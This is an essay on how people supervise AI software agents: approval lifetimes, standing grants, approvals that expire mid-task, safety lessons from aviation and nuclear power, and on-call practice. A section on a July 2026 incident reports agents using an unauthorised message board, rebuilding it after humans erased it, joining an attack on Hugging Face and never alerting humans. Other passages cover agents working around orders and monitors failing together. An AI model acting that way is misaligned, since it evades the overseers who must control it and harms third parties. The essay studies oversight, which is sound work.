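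A rough formula gives the best lifetime. Let c be the cost of one review and h the daily cost of leaving a stale approval in force. If lifetimes are short compared with the time between changes, an approval is stale for about LT/2 of its life. The total cost per day is then c/T + hLT/2, which is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (hL))

An approval should therefore last a tenth as long if it would do 100 times as much damage when stale, or if its grounds change 100 times as often. Nobody will know h precisely, but the square root reduces the effect of errors. If the firm overestimates the damage by a factor of four, the lifetime will be half as long as it should be.

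### Standing approvals for agents with a good record

The opposing proposal is to renew approvals less often and let agents with a good record do more without approval. AWS calls standing approvals "persistent trust grants" and considers them useful for routine operations. Thinking carefully once about whether to grant one could well be a better use of a supervisor's judgment than spending a few seconds on each of 100 identical requests.

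AWS says each of these grants should cover a specific command, a specific resource or a particular form of the command's inputs, and someone must be able to audit and revoke it. High-risk operations should either be ineligible or require reconfirmation at set intervals, though AWS does not suggest an interval. It rejects wildcard grants, which approve every future operation of a given type, because they remove human oversight of all of them. Permission to restart the payment service meets these conditions, but permission to "restart services" probably does not.

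Bengio and colleagues take a similar view of the agent itself. They argue that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, so deployers should relax the requirements for agents that have proved reliable. They describe this autonomy as earned rather than given by default. The proposal also addresses approval fatigue, which they report several AI companies have identified as a weakness of checking each action.

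But an agent's record mainly shows how well the agent works, while an approval often goes stale because something else has changed. Agent 27 could have completed 1,000 merges perfectly and still overwritten the customer records on a night without a backup. A good record is a reason to stop checking whether the agent can perform a merge, but the firm should keep checking that each night's backup exists, however reliable the agent becomes.

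A record also has to be long to prove much. If an agent has restarted the payment service 300 times without harm, the firm can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 restarts cause harm. That rate may be acceptable if the harm is a ten-second interruption, but not if it is deleted customer data. The figure also assumes that future restarts resemble past ones and that somebody would have noticed any harm.

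Replacing the model weakens the record further, because it describes a different system. Bengio and colleagues want deployers to verify an agent's identity and credentials again when its underlying model changes. The firm should also shorten the lifetimes of its standing approvals after each change, then lengthen them as the new model accumulates its own record. Some of the old record may still count if the new model behaves almost identically in tests.

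The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's guidance itself includes periodic reconfirmation for risky grants, and Bengio and colleagues recommend both limiting permissions to the current task and relaxing approvals for reliable agents. The proposals differ mainly on what happens if nobody acts. A standing approval lets the agent continue, while an expiring one makes it stop. The firm can reasonably let the agent continue with low-stakes, reversible actions. For other actions, stopping is the better default, provided the agent has not already begun them.

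### When an approval runs out halfway through a task

An expiry rule can cause the damage that approvals are meant to prevent if it interrupts a task. For example, agent 14 is moving a customer database and is due to finish at 7:20 a.m. If its approval expires at 7:00 and the software immediately cuts off its access, the firm loses orders.

In international aviation, a clearance with a void time lapses at that time "unless the aircraft concerned has already taken action to comply therewith", according to 123ATC's *Clearance Void Time [ICAO]*. The limit applies to starting, so a pilot who is already in the air does not have to turn back. The approval for agent 14 could similarly set a latest start time and a later deadline for finishing the move.

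"Started" needs a precise definition, or an agent could begin a week-long task one minute before its approval ends. Even in aviation, the wording needs clarifying, and Flying discusses what "off" means in a clearance that is void "if not off by" a given time. For a database move, the firm might count the task as started once the agent has changed the first record. An agent that had only read the plan when its approval expired would need a new one.

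Other fields require people to stop because continuing is more dangerous. People in a confined space must leave at once if a prohibited condition arises, even if the job is unfinished. University Hospital in New Jersey tells staff to stop restraining a nonviolent patient if the order expires and to contact the practitioner for a reassessment. This prevents an administrative delay from keeping a patient tied down, but someone must then watch for the danger that led to the order.

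A passed deadline and a failed condition therefore need different responses. If agent 14 runs out of time, it is usually safest to let it finish the current step. If the backup turns out to be corrupt halfway through, continuing may put more records at risk, while stopping leaves the database split between two places. The supervisor who approves the move should decide in advance what the agent must do in each case, because this will be harder to work out at 7 a.m. with orders coming in.

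The firm can also make tasks easier to stop. Agent 14 could move the records in batches of 1,000 and check its approval before each batch, so that it never stops with a batch half moved. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to group an agent's actions into chunks that a person can reverse as a unit. They also describe interventions milder than shutting the agent down, such as slowing, pausing or redirecting it. Stopping between batches is safe only if the business can run with some records in each database. If it can't, the agent should not start unless it has enough time to finish the whole move.

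An agent can predict that it will run late, so it should request an extension before its approval ends. *Permit to work*, guidance from Scotland's Healthy Working Lives, includes an extension procedure in the permit for jobs that overrun. At 6:30, Agent 14 can already tell that it will need until 7:20. It could send its request then, which would give the supervisor half an hour to check the facts again before the approval ends at 7:00.

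The software also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after 24, which is far too slow for a task that ends at 7:20. AWS advises escalating to another reviewer or using a safe fallback, which it says is typically to block the operation. Blocking works well for a deletion that has not begun, but agent 14's approval could expire halfway through the move. The firm would have to choose a fallback before the move starts and test that case on a copy of the database.

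## Whether lessons from aviation and nuclear power hold for software agents

Most of the practices described so far come from fields where a mistake can kill people. The argument for using them with software agents runs as follows:

1. Aviation, nuclear power and a few similar fields run hazardous systems with very few serious accidents.
2. The way they select, train and staff their people is part of the reason.
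3. Supervising software agents is a similar task.
4. The same practices would therefore make that supervision safer.

Few people dispute the safety records of aviation and nuclear power, but it is much harder to show that training and staffing produced them. Software agents also differ from aircraft and reactors in ways that matter to a supervisor.

### High reliability and normal accidents

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes life on American aircraft carriers. Before each landing, the crew set four engines that control the cables that stop the aircraft, and a wrong setting can lose the plane. Up to a dozen people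 may be listening as the crew call out the settings, and any of them can object. Aircraft had landed on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which required about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five habits. People in these organisations keep looking for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the daily work, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most decide in a crisis, regardless of rank.

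The sociologist Charles Perrow was far less hopeful, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however good their staff are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and that no organisation can fully provide both.

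Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons had never caused an accidental war, which seemed to support the high-reliability view, but the archives revealed a long series of near misses. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack was running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a real launch. Deployers that hide seeded tests among real work could cause similar confusion. Sagan also found that military units had reasons to conceal near misses or blame junior staff for them, which limited what people learned from them.

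Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the military was or how well its defences worked. They also think both normal accident theory and high reliability theory classify systems badly. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, yet their accident rates are low, while mining, which he ranked much lower, has always been dangerous. The Berkeley group treated air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that skilled people keep safe. Leveson and colleagues reply that its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

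If this point is right, air traffic control's good record is partly due to good spacing, and a deployer that copies the controllers' training without the spacing leaves out part of what made them safe.

### Which practice deserves the credit

Suppose that 80 of 100 hazardous companies rehearse emergencies every month, and that the rehearsals have no effect on accidents. A researcher who visits only the ten safest companies will find that, on average, eight of them rehearse, and may well conclude that rehearsals prevent accidents. To find out whether they do, the researcher would also have to visit companies with bad records.

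Leveson and colleagues accuse the high-reliability research of selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome being studied. Karlene Roberts, one of the field's founders, largely agrees. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, she concedes that most of this research still starts by choosing organisations that researchers already think are, or should be, reliable. The original studies also looked at parts of organisations, such as flight operations on a carrier, rather than whole organisations.

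In a rough comparison of the three original cases, air traffic control and the electricity company relied on careful selection, long training and stable teams. The carriers had young and mostly inexperienced crews, and replaced half of their officers each year and nearly everyone within about 40 months. They still performed very well, so stable teams cannot be essential. All three trained their people continuously, so training is a more plausible requirement. Rochlin and colleagues also followed a ship that lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts and had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise. Judging by eye, they found the risks to people and equipment higher, but they observed this on only one ship.

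Long-term figures do not settle the matter either. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Over those decades the navy introduced angled flight decks, better landing aids and better procedures, and the number of losses also depends on how many aircraft were flying.

Some of what a safe organisation does may serve no purpose. Roberts retells a story, probably apocryphal, about an American gun crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war recognised that he was standing as if to hold the horses, which the crew no longer used.

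Even a practice that works may depend on the conditions in which it is used. Leveson and colleagues note that the organisations in the original studies had almost complete technical knowledge of their operations, and that their methods changed slowly. Safety was also their main purpose, or close to it. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel a day's flying in bad weather with little harm, but a company that sells a service loses money whenever it stops. Hospitals share few of these advantages, and *Safety III* reports that, outside a few targeted areas, they have made limited progress against preventable harm since 1999, despite concerted efforts.

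Selection, training and staffing probably contribute to the safety of aviation and nuclear power, but a deployer cannot tell from those industries' safety records which practices to adopt. That requires studies of single practices, such as the experiments on vigilance or the I-PASS trials of patient handovers. The effects in these studies are smaller and less certain than the safety records might suggest.

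### How software agents differ

The comparison between the fields comes out differently for each feature of the job:

| Feature | Aviation and nuclear power | Software agents | What changes for supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often minutes to respond, sometimes seconds | Many actions within seconds | They must set limits beforehand, because they cannot check every action |
| Number of systems | One crew per aircraft; perhaps a dozen aircraft per controller | Tens to thousands of agents per team | They see samples and summaries, not everything |
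| Updates | Major changes years apart | A new model several times a year | They need retraining after each change as well as by the calendar |
| Simulators | Realistic, because engineers know the physics | Exact copies of the software, but poor copies of customers and outside services | They can practise cheaply, though with less certain realism |
| Failure modes | Mostly known from decades of investigation | Partly unknown, even to the developer | They need practice in diagnosing strange cases, not only familiar ones |
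| Intent | Equipment breaks but does not work around an order | An agent may pursue its task by forbidden means | They need records and limits that the agent cannot alter |

Simulation is the one feature that is clearly cheaper for software. The firm with 60 agents can copy its database, replay last month's worst request to all 26 of its original supervisors, and compare their answers. An airline needs an expensive simulator to do anything similar. However, an agent may behave differently in the copy if something there looks artificial.

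Speed and coupling make the sailor's duty to stop everything harder to apply to software agents. Leveson and colleagues observe that junior sailors may only call a stop, which is almost always safe because the sea around a carrier is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. The firm's agents are more like the busy airport, since halting a database move halfway can lose orders, so letting anyone stop them is a good rule only where the engineers have first made stopping safe.

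Frequent updates also make it harder to learn from incidents the way aviation does. An aircraft accident report may take a year or two, but the aircraft type will still be flying when it appears. After a serious incident with AI agents in July 2026, the evaluation organisation METR called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then, a firm that changes its model every three months might no longer be using the one under investigation. Findings about the firm's permissions and procedures would still be useful, even if those about the old model's behaviour no longer applied.

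The deepest difference is intent, because a software agent may work around an instruction, but older fields have some experience with this too. Banks and nuclear plants have long had to guard against dishonest employees as well as faulty equipment. They divide a dangerous task between two people, restrict access, and keep records that the person doing the work cannot change. These precautions are a closer model for supervising such an agent than a pilot's emergency checklist.

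### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

The July incident shows that software agents can operate at a far larger scale than anything in a control tower. OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, which it had meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

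People had already intervened once. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI system, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, addressed the weakness it had found, erased the messages agents had left there, and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents set up a new board the next day. The decision to restart had relied on the problem being under control, and it was not.

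Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, hundreds of agents switched from other projects to the attack within hours. A supervisor who went home after a night shift could have returned to a completely different situation and an outdated handoff note.

By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 600 an hour over five days. If a person needed four minutes to judge each one, as in the firm with 60 agents, almost 40 people would have had to work nonstop for all five days. Agents also leave transcripts of their reasoning and actions. METR obtained about 1,300 of these, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person would need about 38 working years to read them all.

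The agents did not make up for this by calling for help. A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents tried to. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board instead. A supervision scheme that relies on the system to request help, like Waymo's remote assistance, would have received no requests.

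METR's three investigators could not read everything either, so during their six days at OpenAI they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to do the reading. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of reports, with errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were describing. The investigators saw no deliberate deception by the agents they relied on but were not confident they would have caught it.

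This is strong evidence about scale and speed, but weaker evidence about supervisors. It shows that no team could have supervised these agents successfully by reading everything. However, no trained team had been assigned to approve the agents' actions, so the case cannot show that such a team would have failed. Most of the agents involved also ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and METR did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

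### Can trained people supervise such systems at all?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues against relying on supervisors. Green compared what 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms expect of people with research on what people do. He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the task, and that the policies do harm because officials feel able to adopt a flawed system if a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Requiring a supervisor can therefore leave the public worse off if the government would otherwise have rejected the system.

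Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, but others extend the worry to agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act fit poorly with systems designed to run largely without people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to critical thinking as well as technical skill.

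Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that aviation and nuclear power do not have. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next model on it. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident plans that are easy to skim, and the next supervisors will find bad plans even harder to spot. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Some of their evidence on fading skills is also early, and the colonoscopy studies show how mixed such evidence can be.

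The strength of the objection depends on the task. Nobody could have followed 1,200 agents by reading their messages, and a law assigning a person to do so would have made someone responsible in name only. Judging one request at a time, with four minutes, good records and regular breaks, is much more like baggage screening, which people do imperfectly but usefully. Green's remedy allows for this difference, because agencies would have to show evidence that people can carry out the proposed oversight before they adopt the system. For the firm, this would mean publishing how often supervisors catch seeded faults, not just stating that it has supervisors.

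Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to design for better supervision. Supervisors could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it does not anchor them. The software could group related actions so that their combined effect is easier to see. The firm could bar people from approving actions they stand to gain from. Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a supervisor's judgment is failing. But people often dislike software that slows them down, and tracking how long each supervisor spends on a request is a form of workplace surveillance. It is also unclear how much these measures would achieve together.

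Another reply is to have software monitor the agents and people review what it passes on. At 600 messages an hour, a monitor that passed on 2 percent would leave 12 an hour for people to judge, which two supervisors could handle. But safety would then depend on what the monitor misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of serious problems. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. If they run on the same model and share half their misses, both will miss 5 percent. Leveson and colleagues give the space shuttle Challenger as an example of wrongly assuming that a backup will fail independently. Its rocket joints had a second seal in case the first failed, but the failure of one led to the failure of the other, and having the backup had made managers more willing to launch.

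The most dependable reply is to limit what the agents can do. Perrow thought society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Leveson and colleagues make a milder engineering argument, that removing a hazard usually works better and costs less than adding a backup. For example, the firm could hold all deleted data for 30 days in a separate store that no agent can access. If a supervisor wrongly approves a deletion, there is still a month in which somebody may notice the mistake. The delay gives software some of the safety margin that spacing gives aircraft. The approach has limits, because nobody can recall an email, and privacy law may require the firm to erase some data promptly. But it makes the other two replies easier, because supervisors and monitors then don't have to catch as many errors.

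### The moral crumple zone

A badly placed supervisor may still be useful to the deployer as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases included Three Mile Island, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the misleading control panel, and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft.

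The law can push blame in the same direction. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that regulation normally assumes that the people it holds responsible know the risks and can control them. With software agents, the developer knows most about how the model fails, the business using the agent knows most about the setting, and the agent chooses its own way to reach a goal. Reed and colleagues would keep the business primarily responsible but give other parties a share that matches their knowledge and control. Without a division like this, blame may fall on the person named in the approval log because that person is the easiest to identify.

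A supervisor can deserve part of the blame. Prosecutors charged only the Uber safety driver in Tempe, but she had been looking at her phone. Elish's idea is a warning about inquiries that stop at the supervisor, and it does not excuse every supervisor. To guard against an unfair inquiry, the firm can record, for each approval, what the screen showed, how many requests were waiting, how long the supervisor had been on duty and which options the software offered. If a supervisor approved a harmful deletion in 15 seconds, these records would show whether they had been careless or had 50 agents waiting. The records would also help an honest firm find the cause, though a dishonest one would have a reason not to keep them.

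### Engineers on call

The software industry also runs systems that never stop, and in some respects its practices are a closer model than aviation's. Large online services have on-call engineers who carry a pager or phone and must respond to alarms within minutes. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Betsy Beyer, Chris Jones and colleagues, describes how Google organises this work.

Much of software operations practice suits agents because it assumes constant change. Google found that about 70 percent of its outages came from changes to a running system, so its engineers release a change to a small part of the service first, watch it, and reverse it quickly if something goes wrong. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update without this kind of gradual release and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

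The book also treats attention as limited, allowing an engineer at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift because each takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause and writing it up. Anyone handing over responsibility for a serious incident says so explicitly and stays until the other person has firmly accepted. Engineers rehearse by role-playing past incidents, and Google also runs large drills in which teams deliberately disable real services. Afterwards, they write reviews that look for causes in the system instead of blaming individuals, as happens in a moral crumple zone.

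The on-call tradition fits less well where agents differ from ordinary software. On-call engineers wait for an alarm, which a failed website usually sets off but a harmful action that an agent completes successfully may not. A five-minute response that would be fast for an outage is slow for a deletion. Online services can tolerate a planned amount of failure because most outages end without lasting damage, but the same allowance would be reckless for irreversible actions. The evidence for these practices is mostly the experience of successful companies, which again means selecting on the dependent variable.

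The firm could combine the two models. Its six supervisors would stay at their seats to judge requests, with the breaks, seeded tests and handoffs used in aviation and nuclear power. An engineer on call would take over anything that needs investigation, such as agent 22's repeated requests for access after refusals, so that supervisors with a queue do not have to stop answering agents to find the cause. Once a month, the engineers could make one agent in a copy of the system misbehave without requesting anything, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.
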